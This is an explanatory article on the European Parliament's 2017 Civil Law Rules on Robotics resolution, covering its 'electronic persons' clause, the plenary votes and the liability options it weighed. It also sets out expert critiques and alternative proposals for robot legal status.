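# Electronic personhood for robots: the European Parliament's 2017 resolution and what became of it

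## What did the European Parliament ask for in 2017?

On 16 February 2017, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) adopted a resolution titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). They asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on who should pay when a robot causes damage. They also made requests on research ethics, driverless cars, care and medical robots, and jobs. The resolution has 68 paragraphs and an annex. Its best-known item by far is paragraph 59(f) ("the clause"), the last of six options for the Commission to examine. Under this option, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might, in the long run, have the status of "electronic persons", themselves responsible for making good the damage they cause.

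The vote did not change any law or give robots any rights or duties. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation, which Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend and vote on. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows Parliament to request a proposal through a legislative initiative resolution. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons, according to the press release reprinted in EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The clause on electronic personhood was even weaker than the request for a law, because Parliament only wanted the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the option when assessing the impact of a law that had not yet been proposed.

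### Legal persons and liability

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, own assets, sue and be sued. Human beings are natural persons, while companies are artificial ones. A company can own a warehouse and be sued in its own name, and if it loses the lawsuit, it pays from its own assets. Lawyers could discuss extending legal personality to machines because it does not depend on being human. In 2017 the law treated a robot as a thing. It owned nothing and nobody could sue it, as MEPs acknowledged in recital AD (recitals are the "whereas" statements that give a resolution's reasons).

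European law has several ways of deciding who must pay when a robot causes harm. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. Under fault liability, the pedestrian must show that someone was careless, for instance that the operator sent the robot out with a worn brake. Under strict liability, the pedestrian must show only the injury and that the robot caused it, and the person designated by law, perhaps the owner, pays. Under product liability, the producer pays. A 1985 EU directive made producers liable for damage caused by defective products without proof of fault, but the injured person still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

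Parliament worried that existing liability rules would not cover some robots. A machine that learns from its own experience may do something nobody foresaw, even though no operator was careless and perhaps nothing was defective when it left the factory. In recital AF, MEPs wrote that "the traditional rules will not suffice" once robots decide for themselves, because nobody could tell from those rules who has to pay. This is in some tension with recital AD, where they accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could face strict liability for what a robot does, since strict liability does not require anyone to have foreseen the harm.

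### From the working group to the plenary

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence in 2015. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, became rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through committee and plenary. Her draft of 31 May 2016 already included the idea of electronic persons. Six other committees, from transport to employment, gave opinions on it, and Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's records, lists 926 amendments in the file. On 12 January 2017 the Legal Affairs Committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to Out-Law's *New rules for robots backed by European Parliament committee*, which appeared before the approved text was public, that text would be broadly similar to the draft.

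Parliament held the plenary debate on 15 February, the day before the vote. According to the summary in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, Delvaux opened by clarifying that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of assimilating them to humans. She also discussed the effect of robots on work. In the transcript by the European Parliament (2017), she calls for a rational debate, backed by expertise and studies, on a universal income and how to finance it, and adds that she does not want the debate killed before it has begun.

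The committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) included a recital on the risk that robots would take over much human work without new jobs replacing the lost ones. It suggested examining a tax on the work of robots, or a fee for using them, to pay for the support and retraining of people who lost their jobs. MEPs deleted this in the plenary vote. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the liberal group, ALDE, had also asked for separate votes on the two halves of paragraph 44. MEPs easily passed the first half, on the consequences of robotics for social security systems. They rejected the second, which called for a broad debate on new models of employment and on tax and welfare systems, including the possible introduction of a general basic income.

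Delvaux was bitter about the result. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes a tweet in which she blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate, and Insurance Journal (2017) reports her disappointment that her colleagues "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". Agence Europe also wrote that the many amendments had spoiled her text. The official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017) in their Polish edition, support a milder view. The plenary deleted three passages: the recital on the robot tax, the half-paragraph on basic income, and item 59(g), which had followed the personhood clause in the list of options. It accepted three amendments, two of them from Delvaux's own group, and left the part on liability nearly unchanged.

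Parliament kept one recital on the social effects of robotics, by 309 votes to 301. The recital warns that robotics may concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority.

### The votes, and who wanted the clause

The minutes also settle a confusion about the figures. These are the main results:

| Subject of the vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution as a whole | 396 | 123 | 85 | Adopted |
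| Deleting the clause | 285 | 313 | 20 | Rejected |
| Asking whether robots need a new legal category (recital AC, second part) | 433 | 170 | 7 | Kept |
| The word "strictly" in recital AD | 451 | 138 | 20 | Kept |
| Debate on a general basic income (paragraph 44, second part) | 286 | 328 | 8 | Removed |
| Examining a tax on the work of robots (recital K of the committee's text) | 288 | 302 | 22 | Removed |
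| Asking whether an EU agency should run the robot register (paragraph 2, second part) | 412 | 202 | 14 | Kept |

Parliament adopted the whole text by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, as Agence Europe, Insurance Journal and Parliament's press release all report. A request under Article 225 needs a majority of all the members of Parliament, which in 2017 meant 376 of 751 seats, so the resolution passed with 20 votes more than it needed. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its online database of procedures, the Legislative Observatory, wrongly gives the result as 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Those figures come from a separate vote, requested by the liberals, on the word "strictly" in the passage on who could be strictly liable for a robot. That vote came two places before the final one, and somebody at the Observatory most likely copied the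 wrong line.

Parliament voted separately on the clause. Two identical amendments would have deleted it, one from a group of at least 38 MEPs and the other from EFDD, a Eurosceptic group. Signatures on the first amendment and its companion amendments changed until the end, with four EPP members withdrawing theirs and three members of ECR, the conservative group, adding theirs. The deletion failed by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions. VoteWatch, an organisation that tracked voting in Parliament, reported the same result as 51% for the clause and 46% against, in an analysis that Agence Europe dates to 8 May 2018. The 313 to 285 result applies only to the clause, though it is sometimes given as the result for the entire resolution. If fifteen members had changed sides, the resolution would have passed without any mention of electronic persons.

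Left and right did not divide on it in the usual way. Parltrack breaks the vote down by group and country, and some of the delegations look like this:

| Delegation | For deleting the clause | For keeping it | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social democrats (S&D), Germany | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| Social democrats (S&D), Spain | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Social democrats (S&D), Italy | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Centre-right (EPP), Poland | 1 | 20 | 2 |
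| Centre-right (EPP), France | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| Centre-right (EPP), Germany | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Liberals (ALDE), Spain | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Greens, Germany | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Radical left (GUE/NGL), Germany | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Conservatives (ECR), Poland | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Far right (ENF), France | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Eurosceptics (EFDD), Italy | 0 | 13 | 0 |

German Greens and the French far right voted to delete the clause. Most German social democrats and most Polish Christian democrats and conservatives of the EPP voted to keep it, while Italian social democrats voted against their own rapporteur's text. The Italian members of EFDD voted against an amendment that their own group had tabled. Delvaux's phrase "coalition of the right" may fit the votes on jobs, but it does not fit this one, because much of the centre-right voted to keep the clause. The EPP also did not object to legislation on robots as such.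 The EPP Group's *AI* (2017), a statement from the morning of the vote, lists liability for damage and ethical standards among the reasons for adapting civil law.

The clause also had less support than the general question behind it. In the second part of recital AC, Parliament asked whether the law should create a new category for robots, "with its own specific features and implications", and 433 members voted for that part, 120 more than voted to keep the clause. MEPs showed similar openness in paragraph 56, where they noted that responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot "at least at the present stage". The liberals had asked for a separate vote on those six words, and the plenary kept them.

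### The definition, the register and the agency

Before anyone could apply special rules to robots, the law would need to define them. In paragraph 1 Parliament asked the Commission for common EU definitions and listed the characteristics of a "smart robot" that these should take into account:

- it acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it analyses those data;
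- it learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion);
- it has at least a minor physical support;
- it adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment;
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

Parliament's definition of a smart robot makes learning optional, so a machine that only follows fixed rules could qualify if it adjusts to its surroundings, although the argument about gaps in the law rests largely on machines that learn. The definition also requires a physical support, which seems to exclude software that runs on somebody else's servers. Parliament was inconsistent on both points. The annex repeats the criteria without saying that learning is optional, and its section on liability covers "robots and artificial intelligence" together. MEPs defined autonomy modestly, as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control.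 Recital AA describes this autonomy as purely technological.

Parliament also wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, though only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories". The Commission would first have to decide which kinds of robot needed registration. The stated purpose was traceability, so that people could identify the machine involved in an accident. The register would also help put the other recommendations into practice, including the compensation funds on the list of options.

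A new European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence might run the register. In her draft of May 2016, Delvaux called for the creation of such an agency. By January 2017 the committee had softened this to asking the Commission to "consider the designation" of one, and Parliament kept the softer request in the final text. A Greens/EFA press release from the day of the vote, *EU Commission must create a legal framework* (2017), nonetheless reported that Parliament "called for the creation" of an agency. MEPs had in mind a body that would employ regulators alongside outside experts and supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to public authorities in the EU and the member states. It would also monitor uses of robots across sectors, recommend rules where needed, and report to Parliament every year. The Commission later declined to set it up.

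Parliament also said that the car industry had the most urgent need of common rules. Where surgical robots are used, it wanted a human surgeon to make the final decision on carrying out a treatment. It wanted all advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic that contributed to the machine's decisions. This could matter as much to an injured person as any rule on liability, since it may be impossible to prove what went wrong without such a record.

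### The charter

The annex ends with a Charter on Robotics, drawn up with help from Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit. It consists of a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and two model licences, one for designers and one for users.

The engineers' code is voluntary. It opens with four principles familiar from medical ethics: robots should act in people's best interests, robots should not harm people, people should be able to decide without coercion how they deal with robots, and the benefits should be fairly distributed. The plenary voted on each principle separately, passing the first by 606 votes to 12 and the third, on autonomy, by 507 to 70. The code then covers engineering practice, saying, for example, that robots should be able to undo their last action or sequence of actions so that a user can return to a safe point in the work.

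Under the code for research ethics committees, the bodies that review studies with human participants should be independent of the research, include people from several disciplines, and have at least one member with specialist knowledge of ethics. Research organisations should monitor approved projects to the end and consider withdrawing approval if a study turns out to be unethical.

Despite their name, the licences are lists of duties and permissions, and the annex provides for no authority to issue or revoke them. Designers should build in obvious ways to switch a robot off, make its decision-making steps traceable, make sure people can recognise it as a robot, and obtain a positive opinion from an ethics committee before testing it in a real environment. Users may operate a robot without fear of physical or psychological harm, but may not collect personal information without explicit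 consent or modify a robot to work as a weapon.

The engineers' code should also "consider humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", and engineers should remain accountable for the effects of their work on society, the environment and human health. MEPs took a similar view of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being. According to recital T, these laws must be directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code.

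## What would an "electronic person" have been, and who would have paid for damage?

Under the charter, people are the responsible agents, whereas the clause would have made the robot itself liable. MEPs listed that option with a particular kind of accident in mind. Suppose the delivery robot's brake works and its software has no bug. After months on the same streets, it has learned to save time by cutting close to a certain corner, and one day it hits a pedestrian there. The operator maintained it properly, and it was safe when the producer sold it. The pedestrian can prove the injury and prove that the robot caused it, but will struggle to name anyone who did something wrong.

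The European Parliament argued for new rules on such accidents in recitals AB to AI. According to recital AD, the ordinary rules work when the victim can trace the robot's act to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. There may be no such human if the robot can learn. Recital AG raises the same concern about contracts, because some machines choose their own business partners, negotiate terms and conclude deals.

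MEPs were less sure of this gap than their rapporteur, Delvaux. In her draft report, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), she called the ordinary rules "insufficient" and wanted new ones on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it does. In the final version of recital AB, Parliament only asks whether the ordinary rules are sufficient. This wording closely follows an amendment in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) by Therese Comodini Cachia, who handled the file for the EPP, and her colleague Tadeusz Zwiefka.

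Another of Comodini Cachia's amendments made recital AH confusing. The draft had the words "strict liability or liability without fault" in brackets to name the type of liability in the 1985 directive. Her amendment turned them into a statement that such a framework "may not be sufficient", which the final text keeps. The statement reads like a doubt about strict liability in general, although Parliament went on to offer it as one of its two main solutions.

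### The options

In paragraph 53 Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate in depth whether to apply strict liability or the risk management approach, which places liability on whoever was able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects. In the accident at the corner, the liable party under the second approach might be the operator, who chose the route, or the producer, who could have limited what the robot was able to learn.

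A law could easily combine strict liability with the risk management approach, since the first determines what the victim must prove and the second determines who has to pay. Delvaux came close to this in her draft when she suggested starting from strict liability for whoever is "best placed to insure".

Under Parliament's proposals, producers or owners of certain categories of robot might have to take out insurance, as car owners do. Motor insurance covers human acts and failures, but MEPs wanted robot insurance to take into account everyone in the chain who might be responsible. A compensation fund would pay for damage if there was no insurance, for example because an owner had let the policy lapse.

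Paragraph 59 adds more elaborate versions of the fund:

- The manufacturer, programmer, owner or user could enjoy limited liability in return for paying into a fund, or for jointly taking out insurance.
- There could be one fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate fund for each category. Contributors would pay once, when the robot goes on the market, or periodically during its lifetime.
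- A registration number would link each robot to its fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the nature of the fund, the limits of its liability for property damage, and the names and functions of the contributors.

The register would work much like a company register, which a supplier can check before giving a firm credit. It would help people who choose to do business with a robot, but not a pedestrian hit by one, who would not have checked the register beforehand.

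Electronic personhood comes last, in a single sentence. MEPs did not specify where the robot's money would come from, how much it would need, who would represent it in court, or whether the producer and owner would remain liable alongside it. They also suggested possibly applying the status beyond accidents, where robots "interact with third parties independently". This fits the worry about contracts, since a robot with legal personality could itself be a party to a deal it had negotiated.

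Paragraph 59 only lists things to examine. The law Parliament requested had to follow the recommendations in the annex (paragraph 65). There, MEPs wrote that an obligatory insurance scheme "should be established", with a fund to supplement it, and repeated the choice between strict liability and risk management. Electronic persons appear in neither this annex nor the annex to Delvaux's draft.

### From the draft to the final text

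The clause and the paragraphs around it changed a good deal between May 2016 and February 2017:

| Point | Delvaux's draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the most sophisticated robots | Electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including making good damage | Electronic persons responsible for making good damage |
| When | No time given | "In the long run" |
| Robots that decide or deal with others independently | "Applying electronic personality" | "Possibly applying electronic personality" |
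| What the fund is for, besides uninsured damage | Investments, donations and payments for the robot's services | Not stated |
| Limited liability | Property claims only up to the amount in the fund, other claims without limit | Offered to contributors, extent not stated |
| Main rule on liability | Strict liability | Strict liability or risk management, after an evaluation |
| Effect of greater autonomy | Less responsibility for others | More responsibility for the robot's trainer |
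| Who is responsible for now | Not stated | A human |

The fund in the draft was unusual because it would have given a robot an income. Customers could pay the robot for its services, other people could donate or invest, and all this money could go into the fund "in the interests of the robot". Delvaux herself tabled an amendment that would have cut words from this item, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*. In the final version, MEPs asked for a fund that would "not only" compensate uninsured damage but never named its other purpose, which looks like an editing accident.

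The passage on limited liability also became vaguer. The draft made clear that the ceiling applied only to property damage, but the item on limited liability in the final text does not. MEPs probably still meant it that way, because the item on the register mentions limits only for property damage and paragraph 52 rules out special restrictions on other claims.

The cautious "possibly" may come from an amendment by Christian Ehler, a German member of the EPP. As listed in Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Christian EHLER related to 2015/2103(INL)*, it would have had the Commission look into the "possibility" of creating and applying the status. The Legal Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the report on 12 January 2017. The clause probably already included "in the long run" by then, because Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article on a bioethics site that opposed the report,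 describes a status planned for the "long term".

Paragraph 56 changed the most. Delvaux had written that the more a robot could learn or act autonomously, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". Under that rule, people would become less responsible as machines improved, and an electronic person would be a natural way to cover the difference. In the final text, greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer, and a human must be responsible "at least at the present stage". An amendment recorded by Parltrack would have gone further, placing responsibility "always" on a human and "never" on a robot. Parliament's wording still allows for an electronic person later, but the text no longer includes the rule that created a need for one.

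The new paragraph also has a weakness. MEPs warned against confusing the skills a robot gets from training with those it learns entirely on its own. The delivery robot learned its habit at the corner by itself, so it is hard to tell who its trainer was.

### An invented accident

In a hypothetical case, a robot injures a pedestrian, whose losses come to €400,000, and wrecks the front of a shop, which costs the shopkeeper €150,000. The total damage is €550,000.

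**(a) The producer is strictly liable and insured.** The two victims prove their losses and show that the robot caused them. The insurer pays both in full if the policy covers the whole amount, and the producer owes any shortfall from its own assets.

**(b) Limited liability.** The law caps compensation for property damage at €100,000, along the lines of Delvaux's draft. The pedestrian's claim is not capped, so the pedestrian receives €400,000 if the liable parties can pay. The shopkeeper receives €100,000 and bears the other €50,000.

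**(c) An electronic person.** The robot alone is liable. It has €200,000 and no insurance. If the victims share this money in proportion to their losses, each gets about 36 cents for each euro lost.

| Arrangement | Pedestrian receives | Shopkeeper receives | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Insured producer | €400,000 | €150,000 | €0 |
| (b) Ceiling on property damage | €400,000 | €100,000 | €50,000 |
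| (c) Electronic person | about €145,500 | about €54,500 | €350,000 |

Giving injured people priority would not help much in (c). The pedestrian would then receive all €200,000, which is half of the claim, and the shopkeeper would get nothing.

Paragraph 52 was supposed to protect people like the pedestrian. Except for property damage, a future law should not restrict "the type or the extent of the damages which may be recovered" merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. In (c), a court could comply fully by awarding the pedestrian the full €400,000, but the robot would still have only €200,000. The paragraph protects the size of the claim but does not ensure that the robot can pay it. MEPs set no minimum for a robot's assets, though one could argue that making a robot with too little money the only debtor restricts recovery in substance, and that they would not have wanted this.

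The compensation fund might not close the gap either, because Parliament described it as covering cases "where no insurance cover exists". A robot insured for €200,000 has cover, even if the damage exceeds that amount. Closing the gap would mean requiring a policy large enough for serious accidents. But then the insurer would compensate the victims, and it could do so equally well if the policy were in the producer's name.

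Clause (c) could still help some victims, though. If nobody was careless and the robot had no defect, they might get nothing under fault liability and product liability, so €200,000 would be an improvement. Delvaux had this situation in mind when she said in a Leaders League interview, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), that electronic personality could serve to raise a fund for the victim where a robot's autonomy means that no one can be held liable. But if the electronic person replaces a solvent producer, the victims get €350,000 less. The clause is compatible with both outcomes. Parliament was also considering strict liability, which could compensate victims who would otherwise have no one to claim from, without creating a new legal person.

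### Robot rights, a pool of money, or a study?

People have understood the clause as a call for robot rights, a plan for a pool of assets like a company's, or a request for a study.

Critics who saw robot rights in the proposal could point to the draft, in which Delvaux had written of "specific rights and obligations" and asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. The committee dropped the phrase about rights, but Pinsent Masons, the law firm that publishes Out-Law, still quoted it from the draft after the committee vote in January 2017. One amendment in committee raised the prospect of human rights for robots and proposed research on robots that might feel emotions or become conscious. Parliament adopted nothing like this amendment, and the final clause mentions only a duty to make good damage. A robot would need some legal capacity to meet that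 duty, because it cannot pay anyone unless it can own money, but any company already has that capacity.

Delvaux herself told Leaders League that the status would work "a little bit like the legal personality of companies", and credited the idea to several experts, among them Professor Bertolini of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa and the Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan. Her comparison is the most sensible account of what the Commission was to examine, but it fits the draft better than the final text. In the draft, the robot's fund could earn money and attract investors, much as a company does. After the cuts, only a duty to pay and a fund supplied by contributors remained, and MEPs did not explain how the two were connected.

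Two liberals from the same political group rejected electronic personhood but disagreed about what it was. In the plenary debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), Dita Charanzová of the Czech Republic called electronic persons "pure science fiction" because robots are not humans. Kaja Kallas of Estonia treated electronic personality as a bad liability rule. She grouped it with strict liability because she thought both take responsibility away from the people who use robots.

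The third reading is right about the clause's legal effect, because the clause is one item on a list of solutions for the Commission to explore. RENFORCE Blog (2018) likewise describes it as a call to analyse a legal solution. Still, the request shows that a majority thought electronic personhood was worth examining.

Delvaux answered that open letter in a press release on 13 April 2018, defending the third reading. According to Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said the experts had read only part of her report. She said it asked the Commission to study what a legal status for robots would imply, and did not call for one. She herself preferred a risk-based approach, under which the person best placed to prevent the risk is responsible.

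The first half of this is true even of her draft, which asked the Commission only to "explore the implications" of the options. The second half is true of her later position but not of the draft, which made strict liability the rule and did not mention the risk management approach. She added risk management through amendments to her own text before the committee voted in January 2017. In the plenary debate she named strict liability and risk management as the two options for liability and left out personhood.

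Her draft was less neutral about legal status than her statement suggests. In May 2016 she wrote that it was becoming "more and more urgent" to address whether robots should have legal status. In October she proposed deleting that sentence, but her amendment kept the call for rules on how a machine could be responsible for its acts. Wording from Comodini Cachia and Zwiefka removed that call from the recital.

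## Why did experts oppose electronic personhood, and do their arguments succeed?

Before Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted on Delvaux's report, it already had a detailed criticism of electronic personhood, in a study it had commissioned from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, finished in October 2016, Nevejans welcomed the plan for special liability rules but called it an "error" to give personhood to something neither alive nor conscious.

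Nevejans's main argument starts from the fact that a company can act in law only because humans act for it. If a human also acts for the robot, she argued, making the robot a legal person is an elaborate step that achieves nothing. If nobody does, the robot has to act in law itself. She thought this was impossible for a machine without consciousness or a will of its own, and not foreseeable within the 10 to 15 years that the draft looked ahead. She thought insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

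The first half of the dilemma is weak. Companies are useful even though there are humans behind every one, because they keep the money and debts of a business separate from those of its owners. An electronic person could do the same for a robot. Defenders of the clause face a harder question about whether the law should allow that separation when the robot injures people.

Nevejans also expected electronic personhood to lead to rights for robots. She imagined a farm robot demanding leave, and a care robot demanding a salary before it would look after an elderly person. These examples were less far-fetched in 2016 than they sound now, because the draft still gave robots rights and an income.

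### The open letter

In early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI, and Nevejans feared it might include legal personality for robots. She says in her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, that she wrote an open letter to fight this "drift". TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April.

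The reported number of signatories rose over time. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, counted 156 from 14 countries on 11 April. Hansens gives 162 for 13 April, and RENFORCE Blog gives 257 for 8 June. The signatories included Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the robotics society of the IEEE, the engineers' association. Delvaux was surprised that some signatories had contributed to the work behind her report.

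The signatories wanted European rules on robots and objected only to the electronic person. Their technical objection, as translated in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, was that the proposal relies on the false claim that liability for damage by self-learning robots would be impossible to prove. They attributed that claim to an overestimate of what robots can do and a view of robots distorted by science fiction.

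MEPs had not quite claimed this in their recitals. Better evidence would also not help in the accident at the corner, where nobody seems to be at fault. Nevejans herself had written in her study that "whole chapters" of civil liability law might need rethinking for damage that nobody can easily trace to human error. The letter's conclusion still holds, because strict liability would cover such damage without a new legal person.

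The legal objection goes through three existing models and rejects each:

- **The natural person.** A robot with this status would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in breach of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- **The company.** A company needs human beings to represent and direct it, and a robot has none.
- **The trust,** an arrangement in which one person manages assets for the benefit of another. It is complex, would not settle liability, and still needs a human trustee.

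Parliament never proposed to treat robots as natural persons. The sociologist James Hughes, quoted by Gizmodo, also called the letter's reasoning circular, since it amounts to saying that human rights for a robot would violate human rights. The letter's argument about companies does not fit the facts of 2018, when practically every robot had an owner or operator who could represent it. Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine "with a human backing it". Under the trust model, a human trustee who looks after the robot's money and answers the victim's letters would be an advantage rather than a reason to reject the model.

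Even if all three objections were sound, they would not rule out a new legal status designed for robots. Parliament had asked about a "specific legal status", and lawmakers have created new statuses before. Delcker traces corporate personhood to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV granted personhood to monasteries. A law could make a robot liable for damages and give it a fund to pay them from and a named human representative, without granting it a right to dignity or a salary. The letter does not explain why this would be impossible.

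The letter also leaves out an objection its supporters made in newspapers, that electronic personhood would let manufacturers escape responsibility. "We are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Nevejans told Delcker, and Sharkey called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that the status would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She added that a cat also makes autonomous decisions but is not held legally responsible for them.

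A signatory writing on RENFORCE Blog reported that a seminar in Utrecht had also raised doubts about whether the EU has the power to create an electronic person. Article 114 TFEU allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the internal market, but it would be a difficult legal basis for an entirely new civil law regime for robots.

### Bryson, Diamantis and Grant

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars had already set out the shielding objection in full in a journal article, *Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017). They start from the premise that legal personhood is a fiction, which a legal system may extend to anything when this serves its ends. Nothing in the nature of a robot therefore rules it out, which undercuts the open letter.

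Personhood also comes in degrees, because the law can assign its rights and duties separately. When asked in 1948 whether the United Nations could bring a claim against a state, the International Court of Justice answered that it could, but that this did not make the UN a state. Anyone who proposes personhood for robots therefore has to say which rights and duties they mean.

A legal right or duty may have no effect in practice if nobody can enforce it. Ecuador gave its ecosystem a right to respect, and in 2011 private citizens used that right to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed, because the constitution let anyone sue on nature's behalf. The UN's duties have been harder to enforce. It took more than half a century to become clear that the organisation could be responsible for its own breaches, and the paper finds that there is still no reliable way to sue an international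 organisation.

Bryson and her co-authors say that, when deciding whether to grant personhood, a legal system should further the material interests of the persons it already recognises and enforce weighty moral rights, with preference for humans where equally weighty rights conflict. They see no moral need for robot personhood. Scholars disagree on what gives a being moral rights, the robots of 2017 did not meet any plausible test, and nobody is obliged to build robots that would meet one.

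Electronic personhood could also let people escape the consequences of what they do. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable for its obligations, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they do so rarely and unpredictably. If a robot is very autonomous, there may be nobody behind it to hold liable. The robot's own account offers little security, since money can be taken out as easily as it is put in. A court also cannot jail a machine or get a meaningful apology from it.

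Their main precedent is the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation that traded in tin. It borrowed heavily and could not pay its creditors after the price of tin collapsed in 1985, so they sued the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the contracts were with the Council alone and that no rule of English or international law made its members liable for its debts.

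The case supports the argument less well than the paper suggests. The paper describes the states as aiming to corner the world market for tin, but the Council's task was to keep the price within a range by buying tin for a stockpile and selling from it. The member states later paid part of the debts in a settlement. The Council was also immune from most lawsuits, and an electronic person would have that immunity only if legislators granted it. The creditors were banks and metal traders who had chosen to deal with the Council, unlike a pedestrian hit by a robot.

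One part of the precedent does apply here. The law that gave the Council its legal capacity did not specify whether the members would answer for its debts, and the judges refused to read such liability into it. The clause likewise does not specify whether producers and owners would answer for a robot's debts. If a law granted electronic personhood without settling that question, a court might well conclude that the robot alone is liable.

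The paper concludes that purely synthetic entities should never become persons "either in law or fact", which is more than its argument supports. If personhood is a tool that comes in degrees, its drawbacks depend on which rights and duties the law includes, and the paper accepts that the benefits could in theory justify them. The argument does show that the clause, as MEPs wrote it, was unsafe to enact.

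In a later blog post, Bryson added that law keeps order mainly by deterring wrongdoing with penalties, and that no penalty a court can impose will matter to an AI system. Companies respond to penalties only because the people who control them suffer. She would hold those people responsible and require them to document how they built and trained the system, and to log its decisions.

### The case for a limited status

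Some legal scholars accept much of this criticism but still want the law to recognise machines as more than things. Gunther Teubner, a legal sociologist in Frankfurt, proposed a legal status for software that makes unpredictable decisions. Under the proposal in *Digital Personhood?* (2018), such a program could make contracts as a representative of the company that uses it. If the program caused damage, its own misbehaviour would count as a breach of duty, "for which the company must stand".

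Under Teubner's rule, the operator of the delivery robot would pay for the accident at the corner even if none of its staff had been careless. The clause would have put the debt on the robot, but Teubner puts it on the company, so the shielding objection does not apply to his proposal. He would also have the law treat people and software as one association when they work too closely together to separate their contributions. Where many programs interact and nobody can identify the one at fault, a risk pool defined by law would be liable.

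For accidents, however, a legislator could reach Teubner's result by making operators liable for their robots much as employers are for their employees. The special status is more useful in contract law. If a purchasing program makes a deal its owner never foresaw, treating the program as the owner's representative explains why the deal still binds the owner.

Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, also looked for a position between object and person. He took the idea of partial legal capacity from German law and contrasted it with the debate on full personality, with Parliament's resolution as his main example. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, examined Schirmer's proposal using a theory that treats personhood as a bundle, much as Bryson and her co-authors do. Treating personhood as a bundle can thus support either a limited status or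 a warning against one.

In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, argues that the whole debate confuses legal personhood with legal agency, the ability to act with legal effect in contracts and business. Slaves in ancient Rome were not legal persons, yet they did business and were accountable for it to a degree. The European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personality. Pagallo finds it unclear which of the two concepts Parliament meant by "electronic persons", and he accuses Bryson and her co-authors of the same confusion. He would rule out full personhood for the foreseeable future but consider registers, insurance, or a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a sum that the head of a household let a slave manage.

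The charge against Bryson and her co-authors is partly a disagreement about what "legal person" means. They apply the term to anything with legal rights and duties, which includes any robot that owes damages. Pagallo reserves it for something closer to the status of a human being. Calling the robot something else would not remove the shielding problem. A Roman master who had not authorised a slave's deal generally owed creditors no more than the value of the *peculium*. This limit protected the master much as an electronic person would protect a producer.

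### Would minimum assets or insurance be enough?

In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), Gerhard Wagner, who teaches private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues that an electronic person would shield the manufacturer from liability and so remove its reason to take care. He reasons that the manufacturer decides how a robot behaves, because the same algorithm runs the whole fleet, and may be the only one able to prevent accidents. He returned to the subject in *Robot, Inc* (Fordham Law Review, 2019).

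Company law sometimes deals with a similar risk by requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of capital. Legislators could require the same of robots, but Wagner considers compulsory liability insurance more efficient. He has a point, since a €1 million reserve for each delivery robot would usually go unused, while an insurer can spread the risk over thousands of robots.

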